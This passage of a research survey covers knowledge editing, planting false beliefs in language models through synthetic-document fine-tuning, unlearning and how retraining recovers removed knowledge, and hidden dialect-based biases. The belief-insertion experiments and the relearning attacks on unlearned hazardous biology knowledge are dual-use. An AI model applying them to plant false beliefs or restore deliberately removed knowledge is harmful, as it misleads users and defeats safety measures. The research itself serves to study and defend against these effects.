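To find out how the old answer returns, they compared the model's activations with and without the opening text. In the earlier layers, the opening text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, but the old answer still ranked below it there. The old answer overtook the new one in later layers, at the end of the prompt, where certain attention heads (units that work in parallel within each layer's attention) added information about it. When the researchers switched off the most active of these heads in a model edited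 with ROME, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and that of the new answer rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads were therefore only part of the cause of the reversal. Xie and colleagues found that similar heads were involved when special prompts recovered answers from models after unlearning.

One explanation is that ROME overwrites the fact in one feed-forward layer, while later attention heads, which it doesn't alter, retrieve the old fact by another route. A simpler explanation is that the heads copy the name from the prompt, since all three kinds of opening normally mention the old answer and copying earlier words is an ordinary function of attention. One could distinguish between these explanations by putting a third name that was never the right answer in the opening text and measuring how often the model repeats it. If the model repeated that name as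 often as it repeats "Joe Biden", the reversals would be weak evidence of what is left in the weights.

### Facts that should change together

An edit can also fail without any misleading text, because facts depend on one another. An edit that moves an athlete to a new team should also change the athlete's coach and home stadium, but not the athlete's nationality. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) called these consequences ripple effects and introduced the RippleEdits benchmark for them.

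Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to make 839 edits to Llama-3-8B in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. AlphaEdit scored 99.2% on the edited facts, but only 60.5%, 43.2% and 62.6% on three measures of whether the change spread as it should. The third measure checks whether the model applies the new fact when the question uses another name for the subject. AlphaEdit scored 55.7% and 41.4% on two measures of whether other facts stayed the same. These results are worse than they look, because Huang and colleagues also gave every method the related facts to edit, instead of leaving the model to work them out.

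Some of the damage may have come from making hundreds of edits to one model, but problems also appear after a single edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 100 separate edits on versions of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. The models scored between 41% and 65% on relation specificity, which measures whether an edit leaves a subject's other facts unchanged. These figures cover only edits that first passed a check, as few as 18 in some conditions, so they are too uncertain for ranking methods.

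ROME's formula may explain why both kinds of error occur. An edit also shifts the values of keys similar to the edited one, whether or not those values should change. Huang and colleagues found that an edit to GPT-J was more likely to break a neighbouring fact if its key was similar to the edited fact's key. They also proved that a matrix can return very different values for two very close keys only if it contains large weights. Related facts may therefore be hard to update together if they have nearly the same key but need different answers.

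The paper's method plans the new values of related facts together and rejects an edit if the plan appears too risky. It raised the three measures of spread to 72.1%, 58.2% and 73.3%, though its efficacy was slightly lower, at 96.2%. This is a clear improvement, but more than a quarter of the expected changes still did not appear.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, is much simpler, and it did best on RippleEdits when the benchmark first appeared. The model can then use the fact like anything else it has just read. However, the old association stays in the weights, and the new fact has no effect once it is no longer in the prompt.

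### Baking cakes at 450°F

In *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the question is whether a model treats an inserted claim like a fact it learned in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues call this belief depth, and they measure it in three ways:

- Generality means that the model uses the claim in related tasks.
- Robustness means that it maintains the claim when challenged.
- Internal representation means that its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

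They inserted 24 false facts, mostly into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts fell into four groups by plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others concerned earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. A third group contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible facts contradicted basic knowledge, for example by stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

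Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive instructions and used the best. For surgical editing, they split each story into single-sentence claims and inserted them with AlphaEdit. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

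The researchers tested generality with tasks that did not ask about the false claim directly. For the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use the false temperature in such tasks. Surgical editing did not, and it often inserted one aspect of a story without the rest.

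In the robustness tests, the model was told that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. It also had to look for errors in a text that contained the claim, and debate another model over four rounds. Claims introduced by prompting or surgical editing did not survive these tests, while claims from synthetic documents usually did. Longer reasoning made little difference. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, at most about 10% of answers switched between the true and the false version during the reasoning.

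To test how the model represented the inserted claims internally, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate true from false statements on general topics, then applied it to those claims. After the model had been prompted or trained on synthetic documents, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. In a stricter test, they inserted 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell the false claims from the true ones. These probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all of those about recent events and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues note that a detectable claim may still have taken hold, because a probe could be responding to some quirk of the synthetic documents.

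Synthetic documents worked least well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text about it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which its developers designed for short facts, not stories. Slocum and colleagues had trouble turning the stories into suitable edits. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding more context blurs the key that AlphaEdit is supposed to change. Inserting many wordings of each claim gave no consistent improvement.

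### Why broad training goes deeper

Synthetic documents might work better simply because training makes a larger change to the weights. Slocum and colleagues tested this by restricting the training to rank-one updates, which did badly after one pass through the documents but became effective after ten. A change as small as rank one can therefore be enough, at least if training produces a good one. The experiment doesn't directly support ROME's update, because such training typically adjusts many matrices at once, while ROME changes only one.

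The variety of the text seems to matter more. In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from fewer different prompts. In the most extreme case, all the documents paraphrased one description. Reducing the variety hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but the model used the claim much less in related tasks. A model can learn to repeat a claim from paraphrases, but it apparently needs to see the claim in many settings to apply it to oven software and bakery budgets. The usual editing scores would not detect this difference, since they mostly test recall of the edited fact or a paraphrase of it.

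Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments on training data suggest the same thing. If a model learns an association from many contexts, an edit based on one sentence is unlikely to change all of the association's effects.

Broad training also has drawbacks. The model needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to adopt most claims, and the full set for each fact came to about 20 million tokens. When trained without the ordinary web pages, the model also tended to bring up the inserted claim in unrelated conversations. Mixing in those pages reduced this tendency, as did beginning each synthetic document with a special tag that the model was not trained to predict, but some of it remained.

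The documents' statements about their own reliability had surprisingly little influence. When Slocum and colleagues added a warning that a document was synthetic and meant to instil something false, the warning weakened only the least plausible claims. Replacing fictional experts and institutions with famous ones also made little difference. This suggests that labelling propaganda in a training corpus may not neutralise it, although the experiment involved fine-tuning on single invented claims, not pretraining on real press coverage.

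Even when broad training succeeds in adding a new association, it may not remove the old one. After training on the cake documents, Qwen3-32B still wrote in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice, then recommended 450°F.

A stereotype also has a less obvious replacement than a fact does. An editor can replace "Seattle" with "Paris", but replacing "she" with "he" after "nurse" would create the opposite stereotype. One could instead choose a value that makes the two pronouns equally likely, but the edit would still apply mainly to "nurse" and words with similar keys. Training on varied documents about nurses of both sexes might generalize more widely, but Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated factual claims and left value judgements and larger systems of belief to future work.

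## Training a model to forget

A knowledge edit needs a new answer to put in place of the old one, and many associations have no obvious replacement. Unlearning needs only a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should still handle well. A developer trains the model to do badly on the first and as well as before on the second. Xu and colleagues write most of these methods as one quantity to minimise,

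λ₁ L_forget + λ₂ L_retain,

sometimes with a further penalty for moving the weights too far. The λs set how much each part counts. Methods differ mainly in what L_forget pushes the model to do.

### Three ways to push

Gradient difference runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set. Let π(x) be the probability that the model gives to a text x, and let L be the average of −log π(x), which ordinary training reduces. The method minimises

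−L(forget set) + α L(retain set).

With α = 0, this is gradient ascent, which wrecked GPT-2 in Ilharco and colleagues' experiment. Because −log π(x) has no upper limit, training can always lower the total further by making the forget set less probable. The formula doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows this process. It compares π(x) with π₀(x), the probability from the model before unlearning, and minimises the average over the forget set of

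−(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(x)/π₀(x))),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula looks opaque, but its effect is simple. Write r for π(x)/π₀(x). NPO pushes each text in the same direction as gradient ascent does, with the force multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start, r = 1, so w = 1. With β = 1, w drops to about 0.18 once a text is a tenth as probable as before, and to about 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable. As β approaches zero, w stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, say that NPO leads to a much slower collapse and balances forgetting and general ability better.

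RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on activations instead of answers. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u, then trains the model so that the activation h(t) for every token t of the forget set moves towards a fixed multiple of u:

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖².

Later layers then receive much the same meaningless vector whatever the text was about.

For gradient difference and NPO, the retain part is usually ordinary training on the retain set. For RMU, it is the squared distance between the new activations and the original ones on retain texts. Neither fully protects the model's other abilities. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tried to remove all of biology from Llama-3-8B, using Wikipedia articles on history, physics and philosophy as the retain set. When they used gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's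 predictions on those articles, its score on the non-biology parts of the MMLU exam fell only from 64.1% to 60.7%, but its perplexity on ordinary web pages rose from 13.6 to 2,870. A model can therefore score well on an exam even when its ability to predict ordinary text is severely damaged. RMU raised perplexity only to 38.6 but lowered the exam score to 54.6%.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

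The retraining test that Deeb and Roger designed has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model can recall and that don't help anyone guess one another. Split them at random into five parts, four of which form the set T and one the set V.
2. Unlearn T and V together.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on T alone.
4. Ask it about V.

If unlearning has only taught the model to withhold this kind of fact, training it to answer T should also make it answer V again.

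Deeb and Roger used four collections of facts. The first, Years, contains 20th-century events and their dates, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975. The second came from MMLU and was sorted into ten largely unrelated subject categories, so that T and V covered different subjects. The third, WMDP-Deduped, came from a benchmark that uses exam questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. They removed questions that tested a skill or resembled another question, which left 785 of 3,260. The fourth, Random Birthdays, pairs invented names with random years of birth, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning.

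Each test used 628 questions for T and 157 for V, mostly with Llama 3 8B. The three unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

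For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Retraining the original model too is a sensible precaution, because practice with the question format can raise any model's score. However, the recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, and the margin over the 25% expected from guessing among four options would be about four-fifths of the original model's.

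This is superficial unlearning, the counterpart of the superficial edits that Xie and colleagues found. The model fails ordinary questions about the unwanted facts, but a small change restores most of them. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to Years so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining.

They also checked whether the test can detect facts that a model hides for some people but not others. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, with other people's birthdays as the retain set. Unlearning didn't change the first half, so the birthdays must still have been there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back up to 83%.

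### Could the model simply be a fast learner?

A capable model learns new facts quickly, so a fast recovery might reflect its general ability rather than anything left in its weights. This is a serious problem for tests that retrain a model on the same facts used to measure recovery. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used such a test, and its results would mean little if it had not also tested a model that had never seen those facts.

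Deeb and Roger's design avoids most of the problem because T contains none of the answers to V. As a control on Random Birthdays, they also took a model that had never learned any of the birthdays and retrained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so T taught it almost nothing about V. The control covers only the invented birthdays, so for the real facts the argument depends on how carefully they chose and filtered the questions.

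Retraining on unrelated text can also restore what a model was trained to forget. After RMU, the Llama model that Doshi and Stickland tested scored 13.6% on biology questions, down from 69.6%. They then fine-tuned it on a general collection of web pages, and its score rose to 69.5%. The full run took 1,000 steps, but 100 were usually enough, too few to teach the model much biology. The 13.6% was below chance because the model often gave no valid answer. When it did answer, it was right 34% of the time. If it had answered every question at that rate, it would have reached only about half of its final score.

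The most general design puts an oracle model, trained only on the retain set, through the same retraining as the unlearned model. If the oracle recovers the forgotten answers just as fast, the unlearned model's speed is not evidence that it had kept them. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on a tenth of the forget set and measured how short a prompt was enough for them to reproduce the rest of a forgotten answer. The oracle did poorly throughout the retraining, so general ability can't explain the larger recoveries in some unlearned models.

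### Birthdays and postcodes

On Random Birthdays, unlike the other three collections, the recovery rate was below 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, although it stayed high with RMU. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, the control model, which never learned them, would have reached about 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learns in pretraining. They tested only one collection of facts learned through fine-tuning, and the result was sensitive to its details. When an earlier version accidentally gave some names two different birthdays, retraining did recover the facts.

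The difference matters because many unlearning benchmarks also fine-tune a model on invented facts and then test whether a method can remove them. A method that does well on such a benchmark could do much worse at removing a stereotype or political slant learned in pretraining.

Even when a model learned a fact through fine-tuning, failing to recover the fact doesn't prove that it was removed. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), Hu, Tian and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They fine-tuned a model on 6,400 questions and answers about these people, then tried to make it forget part of the data using five methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO.

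After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set, the model usually answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense. Hu and colleagues then recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by taking the letter or digit that the model rated least probable at each position. Unlearning had moved the correct characters from the top of the probability ranking to the bottom, where they were just as easy to identify. A model never trained on the postcodes would not be expected to rank those characters last.

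This resembles the image model that scored 2.7% on handwritten digits after Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a task vector. It also casts doubt on the encouraging result for birthdays, since the data and some of the methods were similar. But the technique depends on knowing what form the answer takes. A postcode has six characters from a short list, whereas a political judgement could take many forms.

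### Unlearning the sentence instead of the name

Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested that training on text about the same topic is the best way to bring forgotten knowledge back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) pointed out that BLUR's collections of text differed in size, so models had trained on some for more steps than on others. When they allowed the same number of steps for each collection and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of same-topic text disappeared. For trivia about Harry Potter, the filler text "Lorem ipsum" brought back about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

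They then compared topic with sentence structure on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A version of Llama 2 that had learned all of them had to forget ten authors. Each test question gave the place and date of birth of one of these authors and asked for the author's full name. Before the test, Yoon and colleagues retrained the model on one of two collections:

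- other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born
- questions in the same form about the full names of other authors.

They measured how alike two sentences are by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. The first collection scored 0.23 for similarity to the test questions, and the second scored 0.45.

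After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first collection brought back none of the names, even though it was about the right people. The second brought them back within a few steps without mentioning them. Similar sentences also restored the names better than similar topics after unlearning with NPO or SCRUB. SCRUB removed the names fastest, but they returned completely.

The cause seems to be that the answers in the forget set all begin with similar words, such as "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues measured separately how improbable these shared words and the names became. As unlearning continued, it suppressed the shared words increasingly strongly relative to the names. Retraining on other authors made the shared words probable again, and the names then became probable again too.

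If repetitive wording is the problem, varying it should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set and repeated the experiment with gradient ascent. Unlearning now suppressed names and shared words about equally, and after 50 steps of it, no names came back in retraining. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, so unlearning damaged it less. On the retain set, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 0.41, compared with 0.10 before paraphrasing. However, the retraining questions kept their original wording, so they were less like the new forget set (0.22) than the old one. Retraining on equally varied questions about other authors would be a harder test.

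The same thing could happen with a stereotype. If every example in a forget set starts with "The nurse said that she", unlearning might mainly suppress the opening and barely change the choice of pronoun.

### One reply or 128

Most unlearning benchmarks look at a single reply, which the program builds by taking the most probable token at each step. Chatbots usually draw tokens at random instead, so a less probable reply sometimes appears. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measured how much the most revealing of k replies gives away. If each reply scores 1 when it contains the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the chance of a 1 is p, the expected result is

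leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An answer that appears in only 1% of replies has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128.

The table shows results on TOFU for Llama 3.2 1B, averaged over questions.

| Version of the model | One reply | Best of 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Oracle, never trained on the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
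| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

NPO's score of 0.745 is better than it looks, because the oracle scored 0.622 by guessing. Given enough attempts, a model can often guess an invented author's field or birthplace. NPO closed a little over half of the gap between the original model and the oracle.

A lucky guess can easily be mistaken for memory, as an example from a news benchmark shows. The question was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer was 669. After NPO, the model's most probable reply was unrelated text, but one of 64 randomly sampled replies gave 669. So did one of 64 replies from the oracle, which had not been trained on the article.

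Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, which repeatedly samples replies during unlearning and adds leaking replies to the forget set. RULE scored slightly higher than the oracle on the retain set and almost eliminated leaks, but its leak score of 0.041 is far below what a model without the knowledge would get. A leak score matching the oracle's would have been better evidence of removal than this lower one, because the model now either gives no definite answers to these questions or still has the right answers and avoids them.

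Repeated sampling can also miss knowledge the model still has. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the accuracy of a model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% no matter how many replies the researchers sampled. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, which used a different model, NPO reduced accuracy on such questions to 25.9%, but retraining raised it to 66.7%.

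### Methods that withstand retraining

The same paper offers an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to undo, and a method that resists retraining much better. The researchers found the directions along which the activations of Llama 3.1 8B varied most across the forget set. Several unlearning methods mostly changed the activations along those few dominant directions, which many texts share. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change there, but much less of it along minor directions, where activations vary little. Under simplifying assumptions, the share of the change along direction k that T steps of retraining reverse is about

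1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose that one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

The remedy is to unlearn along minor directions. The researchers started from MLP Breaking, a method that trains the model's feed-forward networks so that their outputs on the forget set are at right angles to the original ones. They combined it with CIR, a technique from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) that filters the dominant directions out of each weight update. Their own addition, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes those directions from the activations before calculating the loss.

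They then ran Deeb and Roger's retraining test. The scores are the average probability of the right answer, in percent, so guessing gives about 25.

| Method | Years: unlearned → retrained | Biology: unlearned → retrained | MMLU after unlearning Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| NPO | 27.9 → 63.4 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 33.0 → 64.3 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 56.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 → 51.5 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 60.8 |
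| MLP Breaking + CIR | 32.7 → 39.4 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 64.6 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 30.9 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 63.8 |

With both additions, retraining restored almost none of the removed knowledge, and the model kept nearly all of its general ability. CIR accounted for most of the effect. MCU lowered the scores further when added to CIR but made little difference on its own. On questions about computer security, CIR worked slightly better with a rival technique than with MCU (28.5 versus 31.6 after retraining).

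NPO scored 66.7 on biology, higher than the original model's 64.0, so retraining must have taught the model something, perhaps the question format or some shared biology. The last method's low scores are more impressive as a result, since its model had the same opportunity to learn.

The method also worked on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. In a tougher test, the researchers trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on T. This brought accuracy on the biology questions in V back to 64.7 after gradient ascent, but raised it only from 23.9 to 28.0 with CIR and MCU. One weakness is that the researchers chose the number of directions to remove partly by looking at scores after retraining, though most other choices gave similar results.

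They didn't test whether clever prompts or compressing the weights could recover the facts, though compression has done so with some other unlearned models. The theory also explains only why changes along minor directions are hard to reverse. Even if retraining a model to restore a fact is impractical, the fact could still be in the weights, and a different technique, like the one Hu and colleagues used on postcodes, might find it.

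*Spectral Unlearning*, a recent method, keeps the usual losses but changes how training turns them into weight updates. It treats each weight matrix as a whole, whereas the standard approach scales the update to each weight separately. With every loss the researchers tried, this reduced recovery of the forgotten material during retraining. The spectral version of NPO stayed close to the oracle throughout retraining, which is stronger evidence of forgetting than a low score alone.

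*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) presents JensUn++. Models unlearned with this method didn't regain the forgotten knowledge when the researchers continued training them on the retain set or unlearned four topics one after another. These tests are milder than retraining on part of the forget set, but they resemble what happens when a company keeps updating a model. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, models unlearned with DareU recovered forgotten TOFU answers more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than a model that had never seen the answers, so some of the knowledge evidently remained.

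All these tests concern knowledge that a researcher can list as separate questions and answers, which is hard to do for a stereotype. If a model unlearned the link between occupations and pronouns, retraining it on sentences about engineers and secretaries might make "she" likely after "nurse" again. This could happen because the link had survived in the weights or because the model generalized from the new sentences. Researchers could tell which only by comparing the model with an oracle that had gone through the same retraining.

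## Associations that survive when the obvious ones are gone

Most removal methods start from a list of examples, such as gendered word pairs, toxic comments or questions about a forbidden topic. A model can learn the same association from text outside the list. It can react to a proxy, a feature that stands in for another, as dialect can for race. It can infer a deleted fact from hints scattered across many documents. It can also acquire a trait from another model's output, even when nobody can find the trait there.

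### Dialect as a proxy for race

Sociolinguists have long used the "matched guise" technique, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri et al., 2024) adapted it to language models. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "am" instead of "be". Each prompt consists of "a person who says", the tweet, and "tends to be", and the researchers measured the probability the model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. The prompt never mentions race. Unpaired tweets with different meanings gave similar results overall.

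They tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies of American stereotypes that began in 1933. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Those three were also among the top five that participants chose for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies.

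The strongest adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive when the prompt named African Americans and all negative when it contained only the dialect. Both models had been trained with human feedback, which favours the answers people rate more highly. To see what this training changes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had not had it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the top adjectives rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5 when the prompt named African Americans. With dialect alone, it was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two models may differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits suppression, in which training removes the stereotype from answers about the named group but leaves it in responses to the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues note that common human-feedback datasets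 contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

The dialect also affected decisions. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. These percentages don't predict verdicts in real courts, but the tweets alone account for the gap. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text indicated that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the stereotypes.

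After Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the gender direction from word embeddings, "nurse" stayed near "receptionist" because other coordinates were correlated with gender. Proxies, such as dialect for race, preserve associations in the same way on a larger scale. A forget set built from sentences that name a race would omit the link between dialect and "lazy".

### Sorting words under "black" and "white"

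Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, looked for stereotypes in models that reject them when asked. When a question on a standard bias benchmark didn't give enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

Their test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. The prompt gives a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, some about weddings and some about offices. The model has to write one of the names after each word. The score is

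bias = (wedding words given to Julia / all words given to Julia) + (office words given to Ben / all words given to Ben) − 1.

The score is 1 for a perfect stereotype, 0 for no association and −1 for a perfect reversal. In one typical answer, GPT-4 sorted fourteen school subjects under "girl" and "boy". It put five arts subjects and two sciences under "girl", and five sciences and two arts subjects under "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another answer, GPT-4 put all eight pleasant words under "white" and all eight unpleasant ones under "black", for a score of 1.

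Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes, covering race, gender, religion and health. The exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names. On sexual orientation, the models tended to favour gay people.

Researchers still dispute what the test measures in people, as *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. For a language model, the obvious worry is that the prompt forces a choice, which may reflect gloomy uses of "black" that have nothing to do with race. Bai and colleagues' own results give this worry some support, because the bias was strongest for the words "black" and "dark" and weaker, though still present, for African names.

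The researchers therefore also tested the models on decisions. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the White candidate for the executive post. Across all the decision tasks, the models were biased against the disadvantaged group for most stereotypes, but less strongly than in the word sorting, and they refused in about 20% of the tests. So the associations do affect decisions, but less than one would predict from the sorting scores.

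Letting a model reason before it answers may help, though it would not change its weights. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias* reports that this reduces implicit social bias, but only selectively.

### Do newer models still do this?

Three studies from 2026 suggest that these associations do survive, though the effects vary a great deal. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets with Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. In nearly every case, the standard English version scored higher on good traits and lower on bad ones.

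The effect is measured as Cohen's d, the average difference in rating divided by the standard deviation of the differences, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. For "articulation" it was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. When the two versions appeared in one prompt, the gaps usually widened, by 52% on average in DeepSeek-V3. This matters for tasks like ranking job applicants, where a model compares people directly. However, the largest effects involved articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, and a model might rate informal spelling that way no matter who wrote it.

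Kondapally and colleagues found that when the tweets appeared side by side, stating which dialect each was in often made the bias worse. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but they had asked about African Americans rather than naming a dialect. Training might well have taught models to speak kindly of a group without teaching them to respect its way of writing.

They also tried to remove the bias by targeting the proxy directly, fine-tuning Llama to give each African American English tweet the score it had given the standard version. This reduced the effect for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets singly, but increased it for eight of the twelve when the model compared tweets side by side.

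Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked ten open models about possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and measured how much a dialect raised the log-probability of an adjective compared with standard American English. African American English raised the log-probability of negative adjectives by 0.154 on average, making them about 17% more probable. All ten models showed this increase for roommates, and nine showed it for neighbours. Nigerian Pidgin had a similar average increase, 0.123, but a different profile, with "corrupt" and "lazy" associated with tenants and "foreign" with neighbours.

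This support is weaker than its consistency suggests. Abdullah and Orji ran a control that compared people who like red with people who like blue, and the dialect differences were only modestly larger. African American English also raised the probability of both words in some opposite pairs, such as "dirty" and "clean" as descriptions of a roommate, which looks more like a disturbed prediction than a prejudice. The models predicted the dialect much less well, with a perplexity 3.4 times that of standard English, so part of the effect may come from unfamiliar text.

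The third study, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), measured refusals when two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, completed sentences on sensitive topics. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black man, and others gave the instruction in African American English. The statement raised refusals, while the dialect brought them close to zero and made the answers less sanitised. Haq and Saldías infer that safety training responds to explicit words about identity. However, the study tested each dialect with only one rewritten instruction, and the African American English version began with "Yo", so its casual tone or particular wording could explain the dialect's apparent effect.

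None of these studies covers the leading closed models of 2026. They also don't show whether editing a model's activations would work better than training on its answers. Karvonen and Marks's race direction, which also worked when colleges gave clues to race, might work for dialect too, but they did not test this.

### Paris from a list of distances

A deleted fact can also come back by inference. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements that referred to places by meaningless names. One gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, and others gave the city's distance or compass direction from other known cities, all at least 2,000 km away. No document gave its real name, Paris.

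The distances are enough to identify the city. Each one places it on a circle around a known city, and three such circles will usually meet at a single point. Treutlein and colleagues added noise to the distances, so the model had to combine many of them. They trained it on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. When they asked which city a code name stood for, it gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. It did both without writing out any reasoning.

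When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, it essentially failed to infer the location. The fine-tuned model had therefore probably inferred it during training rather than while answering.

Another of their experiments is closer to a stereotype. They trained models on single flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. One flip carries about 0.01 bits of information about which coin it is, and a statistician would need at least 122 flips to be 90% confident. The models seldom named the right rate with much confidence, but those trained on the 80% coin gave 80% a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. The difference was consistent enough to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

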